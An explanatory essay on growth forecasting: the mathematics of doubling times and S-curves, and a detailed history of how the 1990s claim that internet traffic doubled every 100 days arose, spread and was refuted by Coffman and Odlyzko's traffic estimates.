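# Growth forecasts that failed: internet traffic in the 1990s, other broken trends, and today's AI scaling claims

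## Growth rates, doubling times and what a straight line on a log chart assumes

Trend extrapolation means predicting future values by assuming that a past growth rate will continue. Companies, utilities and governments use it to decide how much to build, often because they have little else to go on. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies planned on internet traffic doubling every 100 days. People now use the same arithmetic to forecast how much computing power will go into training AI models and how long a task those models will be able to complete.

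A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. The usual measure of its pace is the doubling time, T: the time the quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If it starts at x0, then after a time t it has reached

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/T)

The exponent t/T is the number of doublings so far. Over one year, a quantity with a doubling time of T days grows by a factor of F = 2^(365/T). The reverse conversion is T = 365 × log 2 / log F, so a quantity growing 7% a year (F = 1.07) doubles roughly every ten years.

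A quantity that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows about 12.6-fold (2^3.65) in a year. Over five years it doubles 18.25 times and grows about 310,000-fold. A quantity that doubles every year, which most businesses would consider very fast, grows 32-fold over the same five years. If both start at the same size, the first is about six times as large as the second after one year and nearly 10,000 times as large after five.

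| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 12.6-fold | about 310,000-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | about 33,000-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 years | 1.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| 10 years | 1.07-fold | 1.4-fold |

Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If a planner uses 100 days when the true figure is 120, the five-year forecast will be about eight times too high.

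On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks like a curve that stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log x(t) = log x0 + (t/T) · log 2. This is a straight line with slope (log 2)/T, so a shorter doubling time gives a steeper line.

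Extending a straight line on a log chart assumes that the percentage growth rate will stay the same, however large the quantity becomes and whatever the date. The chart also makes forecast errors look small. If the vertical axis spans six powers of ten, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two sits a twentieth of the chart's height from the true value, but that error could bankrupt a company that had built capacity to match the forecast.

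### The ceiling that early data do not show

The standard model of growth that runs into a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Call the ceiling K and the starting growth rate r (for exponential growth r = 0.693/T). The growth rate at any moment is then

r(1 − x/K)

and the curve itself is x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))), where t0 is the midpoint, the date at which x reaches half of K.

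On a logistic curve, the growth rate is 99% of r when x is 1% of the ceiling, 90% of r at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% of r at the halfway mark. A quantity can therefore grow tenfold, from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, and barely depart from a straight line on the log chart. That rise takes 3.46 of the early doubling times, compared with 3.32 on a pure exponential, and few real data series are clean enough to show a 4% difference. The slowdown then comes quickly. A quantity with an early doubling time of 100 days goes from 10% of its ceiling to 50% in about 317 days.

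Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that three error-free data points are enough to work out the ceiling of a process that follows the logistic formula exactly. But real processes need not follow that formula. The paper constructs a family of S-curves in which growth is purely exponential up to half of the ceiling and slows only afterwards. Curves from this family with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 coincide until they get close to their limits, so a forecaster with an infinite number of perfect measurements from below half the ceiling still could not identify which curve the data came from.

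Sandberg and colleagues also ran an easier test. The true curve was logistic with a ceiling of 1, and the forecaster had five noisy data points, the last at about 27% of the ceiling. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Both averages are close to 1, but the method started from the assumption that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Forecasters seldom have that help outside a simulation. Sandberg and colleagues also warn that a single estimate is far more uncertain than these averages.

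The most systematic attempt to put numbers on this uncertainty is older. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, a study he made with Alain Debecker, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data, varying the noise in each data point and the share of the curve that the data covered. The output was a set of look-up tables. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error on the ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, gives the same rule with 95% confidence, so the exact level is in some doubt.)

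Modis (2024) later applied the tables to energy in *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*. At 95% confidence, the estimated error on the ceiling is ±2.8% for conventional US oil, where the data cover 85% of the fitted curve, and ±30% for US oil from fracking, where they cover 30%. An error of 30% would be very good for a forecast made from the first third of a curve.

There are two reasons to doubt that it is available. The simulated data came from S-curves, so the tables show the error caused by noise but not the chance that the process follows some other shape. And a forecaster can only estimate what share of the curve the data cover by using the fitted ceiling, which is itself uncertain. If the true ceiling is three times the fitted one, data that appear to cover 30% of the curve cover only 10%, and the forecaster has used the wrong row of the table.

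Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis, an advocate of the method, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data permit, and he advises running several fits and keeping the highest ceiling that can be justified. Even with that correction, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though he points out that this was within the expected error. Sandberg and colleagues observe that early estimates tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the turning point close to the present. They cite a July 2020 paper that used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

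The population of the United States provides a longer test. *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States* (Pearl and Reed, 1920) fitted a logistic curve to the censuses from 1790 to 1910, with a ceiling of about 197 million. Its early forecasts were close, at 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.3% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) refitted the curve with the three new censuses, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The 1970 census counted 203 million people, more than either ceiling, and the 2000 census counted 281 million, compared with 174 million on the refitted curve.

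More data had made the forecast worse. By 1940 the data covered about 70% of the refitted curve and ran some thirty years past its midpoint, so the problem was not that the curve had been fitted too early. Going by the tables, the error on the ceiling could have been perhaps 14%. A later fit to the censuses up to 2000, in *U.S. Population Data*, a short teaching sheet, puts the ceiling at about 443 million. Pearl and colleagues had said that a population keeps to its curve only while the circumstances of its growth undergo no serious change, and that condition failed. Their accuracy in 1920 and 1930 was no evidence that it would hold. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, argues more generally that the short-term success of an extrapolation or a growth curve cannot rule out a later change in the pattern.

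The line on a log chart can also bend upwards, which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. This is called superexponential growth. If each doubling takes, say, 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit within ten times the length of the first doubling, so the extrapolation reaches infinity on a definite date.

### From a trend to a planning benchmark

Most trends on log charts do no harm because nobody bases spending on them. A trend becomes a planning benchmark when organisations use it to decide how much to build, buy or regulate. This happens most easily when construction takes years and builders must commit before demand exists. The economist Henry Aaron, in a presidential address to the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, said that all public policies rest on forecasts, some of them naive extrapolations. He said these forecasts are almost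 always wrong, but he still thought planning without them would be blind.

A doubling time is short and easy to repeat, but people who repeat it usually leave out the margin of error and the fitting window, the span of past data used to calculate the rate. Decision makers often prefer a single number. *Forecasting: theory and practice* (Petropoulos et al., 2020), a survey by some 80 specialists, describes executives who want one sales figure and complain that forecasters' ranges are too wide to use, though research on past forecasts has found those ranges too narrow. When growth is fast, an error in the rate compounds quickly. A company that expands capacity 12.6-fold a year while demand doubles annually has about six times the capacity it needs after one year and 39 times after two.

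A quoted growth rate raises three separate questions: whether it was measured correctly, whether it still held when others quoted it, and whether it would continue. Forecasts have failed on each of these. An accurately measured rate can be out of date, and a rate that is both accurate and current can end the following year.

Measurement errors distort a growth rate most when the fitting window is short. Suppose the window is two years long and the starting count is too low by half, perhaps because early records were incomplete. The calculated growth factor over those two years is then twice the true one, and a forecast five years ahead is too high by a factor of 5.7. With a ten-year window, the same mistake would inflate the forecast by a factor of 1.4. Errors of this size do occur in official data. When Modis updated his curve of AIDS victims in the United States after ten years, some of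 the figures he had used had changed by up to 80%.

A growth rate can also go out of date without anyone noticing, because it is an average over a period that has already ended. Suppose a quantity grows 12.6-fold a year for two years and then only doubles in the third. Someone who compares the latest figure with the one from three years earlier will correctly calculate average growth of 6.8-fold a year, or a doubling every 132 days, but the quantity now takes a full year to double. Forecasters can also be slow to replace an assumption after newer data have overtaken it, a tendency they call "assumption drag". Light (1985), in *Social Security and the Politics of Assumptions*, counts it among four reasons why American Social Security forecasts had been inaccurate. Whether a rate is still current is usually the easiest of the three questions to settle, since recent data either exist or can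 be collected.

Past data alone cannot settle whether a growth rate will continue. The forecaster also needs to know what drives the growth and what could stop it. Modis used to tell marketing managers that his curves showed what would happen if they kept doing the same kinds of things as before. The curves allowed for competitors' new products if the historical data had included some, but a new kind of event would invalidate the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues see knowledge of the subject as the main remedy. An epidemic, for example, cannot infect more people than there are. Such a limit sets a maximum, which is often distant, but doesn't show when growth will stop. The world's oil is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. World production had continued to increase when Sandberg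 and colleagues reviewed the record in 2021.

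## Internet traffic: where "doubling every 100 days" came from

The claim that internet traffic doubles every 100 days began as a fair description of two unusual years, 1995 and 1996. Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation funded the main American backbone, the long-distance links that join the internet's regional networks, and carefully measured its traffic. The backbone carried 1.0 terabyte (a trillion bytes) in December 1990 and 16.3 terabytes in December 1994, so its traffic doubled about once a year. *Internet growth myths* (Odlyzko, 2001) estimated that American backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes in December 1996. Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratories, was among the first to question the 100-day claim and later collected much of the surviving evidence about it.

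An increase from 16.3 to 1,500 is 92-fold, or one doubling every 112 days over two years. The 1,500 figure is an estimate from limited evidence. If it is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the doubling time was anywhere from 97 to 132 days. Odlyzko's table has a question mark for 1995, so the growth may have been even over the two years or come in a shorter, steeper burst. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, was more cautious in its 2001 slides, which allowed for a doubling every 90 days "maybe for a few months" in 1995 and 1996.

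Dreazen (2002), in the Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, attributes the spurt in traffic to two changes. Web browsers such as Netscape turned a network for scientists and academics into a consumer service, and access providers introduced flat-rate pricing, so customers no longer paid for each extra hour online. In 1995 the National Science Foundation also closed its backbone, and commercial carriers took over the long-distance traffic. A country can go through each of these changes only once, so further growth has to come from something else.

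The public measurements also ended when the backbone closed. Most commercial providers did not release traffic statistics, so the last reliable count dates from just before the spurt. The exchange points where networks met did publish some figures, but engineers disagreed about how to read them. In September 1998 a member of the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG), whose mailing list many network engineers read, noted that the public figures showed traffic still growing, but more slowly. Siegel (1998), in *September Effect*, replied that growth at the exchanges had slowed because they didn't have enough ports for the traffic. If so, traffic could have been growing faster elsewhere.

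### From a white paper to a government statistic

UUNET, a subsidiary of the telecommunications company WorldCom, ran one of the largest commercial backbones. Dreazen traced the first formal mention of the claim to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. O'Dell estimated that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. He said the capacity crunch was real and that demand would "far outstrip supply for the foreseeable future".

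The white paper was published in 1997, but its growth rate is from 1995 and 1996. Traffic growth slowed sharply during 1997, to roughly a doubling each year. O'Dell's figure was therefore about right for the earlier period, but out of date, or about to be, when it first appeared in print. A planner who assumed it described 1997 would have dated the fast growth a year too late.

The shortage that O'Dell described did exist. In August 2010 Odlyzko asked members of the NANOG list what they remembered of those years and posted a digest of their replies, *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (Odlyzko, 2010). Veterans of the large networks told him that the spurt in traffic had come suddenly and that the 1997 slowdown was in a number of cases due substantially to a lack of capacity. Manufacturers of routers and optical equipment lacked the technology to handle the traffic, and the established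 local telephone companies were slow to supply lines. Carriers built rapidly in 1997 and 1998 to catch up.

This sequence made the slowdown hard to interpret. If growth had slowed only because the lines were full, it should have sped up again once carriers added more. The construction also suggested that the boom was continuing, and Odlyzko thinks it helped make the claim credible. After the new lines opened, traffic continued to roughly double each year.

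The claim became an official statistic on 15 April 1998, when the U.S. Department of Commerce published *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Page 8 presents it as UUNET's estimate of internet traffic, but on page 2, in the introduction, the sentence "Traffic on the Internet has been doubling every 100 days" appears with no attribution in the text. Odlyzko traced the page 8 reference to the Inktomi white paper. Dreazen found that WorldCom was the only source for both the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, which also repeated the figure.

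The Associated Press then reported that traffic was doubling every 100 days, "the government said". A month later Curt (1998), in the local newspaper column *Internet Info for Real People*, remarked that quotations from the report had spread through the mass media and that the doubling claim was the line that stuck. A reader could now find the same number in a white paper, a federal report and the daily press, and might reasonably have counted three sources, although all three traced back to one company.

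Other figures in the Commerce report should have raised doubts. The department put the number of internet users worldwide at under 40 million during 1996 and over 100 million by the end of 1997, about a 2.5-fold increase. For traffic to grow 12.6-fold over the same year, the average user would have had to generate five times as much. Yet most home users still connected through modems at 28,800 bits per second. A table on the same page as the UUNET estimate shows that the number of computers connected to the internet grew by 52% between July 1996 and July 1997. The department did warn that reliable economy-wide statistics were hard to find.

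### The versions in circulation by 2000

UUNET's chief executive, John Sidgmore, who later ran WorldCom, was the most prominent person to make the claim. In a keynote at a Las Vegas trade show, apparently in 1998, he said that bandwidth requirements were doubling every three and a half months, or growing 1,000% a year. According to InternetNews' *Networld + Interop*, he expected new kinds of device to drive future demand, including "silicon cockroaches" that would communicate with other computers over the internet without a human user.

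Sidgmore's own statements did not fit together well. In an interview from about the same time, he said that WorldCom's internet revenue was roughly doubling each year while the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998) pointed out in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* that UUNET had not recently cut its prices. At steady prices, selling ten times as much should bring in ten times the revenue, so the tenfold growth was probably in something that customers were not buying.

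The figure also varied from speaker to speaker. James Crowe, head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and cited this as proof that the US fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the FCC, wrote in a book that year that data traffic had been doubling every 90 days in 1999. People treated three months, 100 days and four months as the same claim, although traffic that doubles every three months grows 32 times as much over five years as traffic that doubles every four.

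In March 2000 the executive chairman of the London Internet Exchange said that its traffic doubled about every hundred days. Odlyzko checked the exchange's website and found a doubling time of at least 180 days.

By September 2000 the claim covered a much longer period than the one it came from. Kevin Boyne, UUNET's chief operating officer, told the Washington Post that internet usage had doubled every three months over the past five years. That would be twenty doublings, or about a million-fold growth. Odlyzko (2000) calculated in *Internet growth* that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, backbones would have carried about 240 million terabytes a month. With 500 million users, which he considered a generous count, that is 1.5 million bits per second for every user, day and night. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second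 and used them for less than an hour a day.

This calculation requires only the last public measurement, a guess at the number of users and the speed of a modem. Anyone could have done it in 1998, although the result would have been less extreme.

### Capacity and traffic

When UUNET's engineers spoke of very fast growth, they usually meant growth in capacity, the amount a network can carry, rather than in traffic, the amount it actually carries. O'Dell (2000) explained in *Racing with an exponential or the dangers of linear thinking*, a talk at Stanford in May of that year, that the company measured capacity in OC12-miles. One OC12-mile is a mile of line that can carry 622 million bits per second, and a mile of line four times as fast counts as four. O'Dell multiplied speed by distance because an extremely fast link one millimetre long would be of little use.

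The unit is sensible for an engineer, but a total measured in it grows whenever the company lays a longer line, even if nobody sends more data. UUNET had recently spent 400 million dollars on capacity under the Atlantic, and the full length of those lines counted toward the total.

O'Dell's slides gave the network's size in mid-year for three successive years. The increases were 7.3-fold and 7.0-fold, or one doubling every 129 days. That agrees with his remark in the talk that capacity "sort of doubles every four months or so". But he also told the audience that UUNET had scaled its network by a factor of a million in the six years from 1993 to 1999, which requires tenfold growth every year. The last column of the table works backwards from the 1999 slide's figure at that tenfold rate.

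| Middle of | OC12-miles on O'Dell's slides | OC12-miles implied by tenfold yearly growth up to 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 268,794 | 268,794 |
| 1998 | 38,485 | 26,879 |
| 1997 | 5,281 | 2,688 |
| 1996 | no figure | 269 |
| 1995 | no figure | 27 |
| 1994 | no figure | 2.7 |
| 1993 | no figure | 0.27 |

The 2.7 OC12-miles for 1994 equal about 1,080 miles of T1 line, the 1.5-million-bit-per-second connection that a large business might lease. UUNET's entire network would have been less than half of one coast-to-coast T1 line. In 1993 it would have been 108 miles of T1 line, enough to join two neighbouring cities. The government's backbone had about two coast-to-coast lines of 45 million bits per second at the end of 1994, or roughly 400 OC12-miles.

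Odlyzko ran the same test in 2001 with eightfold annual growth. He worked back from 250,000 OC12-miles at the end of 2000 to one-eighth of an OC12-mile in December 1994. He seems to have counted seven years of growth instead of six. Six years gives about one OC12-mile, or just under 400 miles of T1 line, and his conclusion, "Implausible!", holds for that figure too.

O'Dell told the Stanford audience to assume that the network would have to grow by a factor of a million to ten million over the next five years, or 16-fold to 25-fold a year, more than twice the rate on his own slides. He saw no evidence that growth would slow, and his last slide carried the motto "If you aren't scared, you don't understand." The upgrade then under way already required four times the world's annual production of one type of laser.

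In the talk, O'Dell said his job was to have the capacity ready in case UUNET needed it, and the sales staff's job was to make sure it did. He never claimed that customers were sending ten times as much data every year.

O'Dell explained how traffic related to capacity in an email of 28 November 2000, which Gregory Soo (2000) forwarded to the NANOG list. He wrote that traffic entering UUNET's network was doubling every year, which required the network's capacity to double about every four months. Traffic and capacity would grow together in a network of two points joined by a single mile of fibre. But a national network connects many cities, and any computer may suddenly attract traffic from all the others, so the carrier needs spare room on many routes. O'Dell concluded that the statements about traffic and capacity did not contradict each other, because they concerned different things.

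This explains why capacity can outgrow traffic for a while, especially when a network is spreading to new cities, but it can't explain a gap of that size for long. If traffic doubles each year while capacity grows eightfold, capacity per unit of traffic is 64 times as large after three years. Data cannot travel ever longer distances within one country, so eventually the extra capacity must stand idle. If average distances stayed the same, a network that started 30% full would be less than 0.5% full three years later.

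The switch from capacity to traffic mattered because people used the claim to justify building capacity. Capacity grows when a carrier decides to build. If investors and rival carriers mistake that growth for growth in demand, they treat the first round of construction as a reason for the second.

Even people inside the industry confused traffic with capacity. In May 1998 Sidgmore spoke at the Vortex98 conference, where the engineer Bob Lucky asked him about traffic growth. According to Odlyzko (2010), who described the printed exchange in a message to the NANOG list, Lucky clearly thought that Sidgmore had been talking about traffic, while Sidgmore answered about capacity, clearly thinking that was the question.

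People also applied the claim about UUNET to the whole internet. Sidgmore said fairly explicitly at the same conference that UUNET was gaining market share and that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. Part of UUNET's growth may also have come from acquiring two other networks, ANS and CompuServe Network Services, which made its own network larger but added nothing to the internet.

A simple check would have distinguished UUNET's growth from the internet's. If UUNET's traffic had grown tenfold each year while total traffic doubled, its share would have grown fivefold each year, and a carrier starting with 1% of the traffic would have passed 100% within three years. One company can grow this much faster than the total only for a short time, and its growth during that time is little evidence of how fast the total is growing.

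### What the engineers knew

The people who replied to Odlyzko in 2010 remembered the claim very differently, depending on where they had worked. Those who had joined the industry in the late 1990s, especially at small providers, tended to take it seriously, and many had seen similar growth themselves. Hamelin (2010) recalled that outgoing traffic at his company, which ran a tracking service for pornographic websites, rose from one million bits per second to over a billion in about two years from 1998, equivalent to more than 30-fold growth a year. People in this position had little time to think about the internet as a whole and assumed their own experience was typical.

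By the late 1990s, engineers at the large networks, particularly those who had been in the field since the early 1990s, were sure that the claim was false. They told Odlyzko that they had rolled their eyes at UUNET's statements. They couldn't see UUNET's internal data, but they could watch the traffic that the big networks exchanged, and they heard from salespeople which customers had moved and from suppliers how much equipment was going where. They concluded that neither UUNET's traffic nor its capacity could be growing at the advertised rate, and that traffic in general was settling into doubling, or slightly more, each year.

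Odlyzko reports that these engineers didn't discuss this publicly, even within NANOG, but a message from the time suggests that he overstates their silence. In December 2000 Sean Donelan, a member of the list, wrote that its members had covered the topic extensively when the "doubling every 90 days" figure first came out a couple of years earlier. He said they had traced it to a remark by O'Dell and concluded that, at best, others had taken it very much out of context. Either way, the doubts did not reach the people who were deciding how much to build. Donelan himself asked when the internet's growth would bend into an S-curve, and whether it had already done so in 1995 and 1996.

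Several veterans told Odlyzko that they felt bound by loyalty to a small, select group and did not want to criticise one of their own in front of outsiders. Senior managers at Genuity, a smaller backbone company, decided to stay quiet. If Genuity had announced that traffic was only doubling while UUNET spoke of tenfold growth, investors might have suspected that Genuity was losing customers. Any carrier that gave an honest number would have faced the same suspicion.

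The claim was also useful inside companies. In the mid-1990s, when it was roughly true, it pushed equipment makers and local telephone companies to work faster. Later it helped network departments get funding, because expansion plans get little scrutiny when demand is exploding. Odlyzko compares this with network staff telling their managers that the network was 80% full and losing a fifth of its data packets, without mentioning that this applied to one important link at its busiest hour. He thinks few people lied, but many had incentives to keep top management deluded.

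One informant said that engineers at a large provider routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts before the spurt, but that at the peak of the bubble the marketing staff demanded plans for twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary. Odlyzko was still trying to confirm this story when he posted it.

Odlyzko calls the general pattern "information viscosity", meaning that important information does not spread to the people who need it, even though it is not secret. His best example comes from AT&T, where he worked. At the end of 2000, the managers of WorldNet, AT&T's internet service, called him to a meeting. They had been telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, and some customers had asked why AT&T's own researchers put the growth at twofold. The managers had never heard of the research, although Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman had publicised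 it within the company.

He convinced them with his published evidence and additional data from AT&T, and they agreed to stop repeating the claim. He expected them to be pleased, because AT&T's own internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year. The company was therefore doubling its share each year in a market that was only doubling, whereas it would have been losing more than half its share each year if the market had been growing tenfold. Yet many of those present, including engineers, seemed disappointed. Some had believed in the boom, and the story that AT&T was falling behind had been useful for getting more resources from the corporation.

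### The question of intent

WorldCom's officials conceded in 2002 that internet traffic had rarely, if ever, doubled every 100 days, but denied that the company had deliberately misled anyone. They told Dreazen that the number had referred to the total capacity of the company's backbone, which was growing extremely fast as UUNET tried to keep up with orders. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's early architects and by then a senior vice president at WorldCom, said that actual traffic growth had never been close to 1,000% a year. He called the figure an honest description of the demand that UUNET was seeing from its customers. But people familiar with the matter told Dreazen that UUNET had routinely counted fibre-optic capacity as traffic.

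Former colleagues have defended O'Dell on other grounds. Jessica Yu, who had worked at ANS and then UUNET, had heard him present the figure. During Odlyzko's inquiry, she recalled on the NANOG list that O'Dell was describing UUNET's own traffic, using statistics from a limited period (Yu 2010). She accepted that the period may have been abnormal, but thought it unfair to assume that someone who predicts from imperfect data has deliberately misled the public. Morrow (2010) passed on a second-hand report that the person responsible for the data inside the company said others had misinterpreted his numbers.

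Several engineers remembered the original figure as a doubling every nine months, and one of them said O'Dell did too. In reply, Odlyzko cited as evidence against this the Stanford talk, the email of November 2000, and page 8 of the Commerce Department report, which refers to Inktomi. He had never seen a nine-month figure from anyone at UUNET or WorldCom.

The defence is strongest for O'Dell and Sidgmore. Odlyzko accepts that between 1997 and 2001 both men were mostly talking about capacity, and only about UUNET's. O'Dell explained his unit to the Stanford audience and separated traffic from capacity in his email. Neither Cerf's account nor Yu's covers Boyne, who spoke of internet usage over five years. By the time O'Dell's email reached the NANOG list, the Commerce Department's sentence had been circulating for more than two and a half years. Throughout that time, the company with the best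 data on the question had a commercial interest in the higher number.

Odlyzko mostly blames the audience. The abstract of his paper *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences*, which he announced in August 2010, names gullibility as the principal cause of bubbles and describes business and technology leaders who could no longer tell 2 from 10. The replies he received afterwards point at least as much to incentives. The engineers at the large networks knew the difference, and the people at WorldNet were disappointed to learn the true figure.

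Hundt, who had repeated the claim in his own book, told Dreazen in 2002 that the markets had bought it "lock, stock and barrel" and that there was never enough traffic to justify all the networks. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, thought it was a mistake to look for a culprit. He said the companies had chosen to build so many redundant networks.

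## Internet traffic: the actual growth rate and the unused fibre

After the National Science Foundation closed its backbone in 1995, nobody published a total for American internet traffic. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko estimated the total in early 1998 from the data that carriers, exchange points and universities still made public. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* they concluded that US backbones carried between 2,500 and 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997, and that traffic had roughly doubled that year.

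They reached their estimate in several ways, the crudest of which gave a minimum. About 20 million home accounts were each online for some 25 hours a month, receiving around 5,000 bits per second, or about 1,000 terabytes a month in total. Offices had more computers than homes did, so total traffic had to be at least 2,000 terabytes a month.

The public exchange points, where carriers hand traffic to one another, handled about 1,200 terabytes a month in December 1997. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that half of all backbone traffic stayed within one carrier's network, and that 40% of the rest crossed between carriers over private connections. That left 30% for the public exchanges, which implies a total of 4,000 terabytes a month. The 30% is a rough estimate, and if the true share was 50%, the total was only 2,400 terabytes. As another check, the carrier MCI, which was thought to carry 20% to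 30% of backbone traffic, reported 170 terabytes a week that December, which implies a total of 2,500 to 3,700 terabytes a month.

The growth rate of traffic is easier to estimate than its total volume, because an error in the assumed share of traffic being measured cancels out if the true share stays constant. Traffic through the public exchanges rose from 500 to 1,200 terabytes a month between mid-1996 and the end of 1997, or about 80% a year. MCI's own traffic rose from 250 to about 740 terabytes a month over the same period, or about 106% a year. Both rates fall within the 70% to 150% annual growth that Coffman and Odlyzko describe as doubling each year.

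The exchange method also gives an estimate of 1,800 terabytes a month for backbone traffic in mid-1996, more than the 1,500 that Coffman and Odlyzko give for December of that year. Both figures are uncertain, but if the first is roughly right, the burst of fast growth had ended by the summer of 1996. In that case, the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days was more out of date when it appeared in print in 1997 than its critics supposed.

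*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) extended the estimates to 2000. Odlyzko's December 2002 slides, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, added the last two years.

| December of | Lower estimate for US backbones (thousand terabytes a month) | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1998 | 5 | 8 |
| 1999 | 10 | 16 |
| 2000 | 20 | 35 |
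| 2001 | 40 | 70 |
| 2002 | 80 | 140 |

The lower figures double exactly every year, and the upper ones very nearly do. The later rows are therefore probably the 1997 estimate carried forward at a rate that other evidence supported, rather than five more measurements. The range also matters, because over five years, growth of 70% a year multiplies traffic by 14 and growth of 150% multiplies it by 98.

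The other evidence came from networks that published figures. Official numbers from Telstra, the main Australian carrier, showed its internet traffic almost exactly doubling each year from November 1997 to November 2000. Traffic on Hewlett-Packard's internal network doubled each year for at least the two years to September 1998. Some consultants arrived at similar rates. A joint study by J.P. Morgan and McKinsey put growth close to 100% a year, but it drew partly on Coffman and Odlyzko's own work, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

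### A check that was possible in 1998

Some defenders said the claim referred to capacity, which allows a calculation similar to the one for modem users. Odlyzko worked out that if a backbone with a little more than two coast-to-coast lines at the end of 1994 had doubled its capacity every three months, it would have needed over 600,000 lines of 2.5 billion bits per second each by the end of 2000, far more than all the existing fibre could carry.

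The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days was plainly absurd by 2000, but planners needed to know in 1998, when a version of the same test would also have worked. If traffic had been 1,500 terabytes a month in December 1996 and had kept doubling every 100 days, it would have reached about 19,000 terabytes a month by December 1997. Coffman and Odlyzko counted the lines on the carriers' backbone maps and found the equivalent of 2,100 T3 lines, each able to carry 45 million bits per second in each direction. A typical packet crossed about 2.5 of those lines, so the system could deliver at most about 25,000 terabytes a month, even if every line were always full in both directions.

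For the 100-day claim to be true, American backbones would therefore have had to be three-quarters full on average, nights and weekends included. Telephone networks, which engineers could load far more heavily than data networks, averaged about 33%. Another year of growth at the claimed rate would have taken traffic to nine times the capacity of the December 1997 backbones. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that the backbones were actually between 10% and 16% full.

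There were 400 to 500 T3 equivalents in mid-1996, so capacity was growing 2.6-fold to 3-fold a year, faster than traffic. Coffman and Odlyzko suggested, among other explanations, that the growth of 1995 and 1996 had led carriers to plan for more traffic than arrived. A T3 line took close to a year to obtain, so the lines that opened in 1997 reflected forecasts from 1996.

### When a link doubled

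People who expected explosive growth replied that traffic would appear as soon as there was room for it. Jack Grubman, a Wall Street telecoms analyst, wrote, "Capacity actually creates demand in this business." If that were right, low traffic would only have been a sign that the network badly needed more lines.

A British example seemed to support him. On 28 May 1998, JANET, the British university network, doubled its transatlantic capacity by adding a second T3 line. A press release a few days later described brisk use of the new line, with afternoon traffic above 80 million bits per second out of a possible 90 million, and presented this as evidence of suppressed demand. Readers would have concluded that traffic had doubled within a week.

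Coffman and Odlyzko looked up the daily volumes that JANET also published. Capacity had doubled, but traffic from the United States had grown by less than a third. Between the week of 20 to 26 May and the week of 3 to 9 June, traffic rose by about 20%, while average use of the line fell from 52% of capacity to 31%. The press release may have been accurate about some afternoons, but it did not include their number or how JANET had measured them.

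The Swiss academic network, SWITCH, has a longer record. Its line to the United States was its most expensive and most congested, and by late 1998 it was losing more than 20% of its data packets at peak times. In December 1998 SWITCH tripled the line's capacity. Traffic in January was 42% higher than in November, an unusually large jump, but growth then returned to its earlier pace. SWITCH expanded the line from 64 to 155 million bits per second in the summer of 2000 and doubled it that November, and neither expansion visibly changed the growth rate. According to Odlyzko, traffic grew 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic grew about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold.

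Congestion had held back some traffic on both networks, but relieving it produced only a small, one-time increase. Traffic at the University of Waterloo in Canada doubled each year for seven years, a period that included several large increases in capacity. Abilene, a research network for American universities with very fast links, used about 1.5% of its capacity in June 2000 and 4.1% the following April. Coffman and Odlyzko accepted the saying "if you build it, they will fill it", but thought that people would not fill it immediately. They thought the pace depended on how quickly people took up new uses of the internet, which, apart from the web browser, took about a decade to spread.

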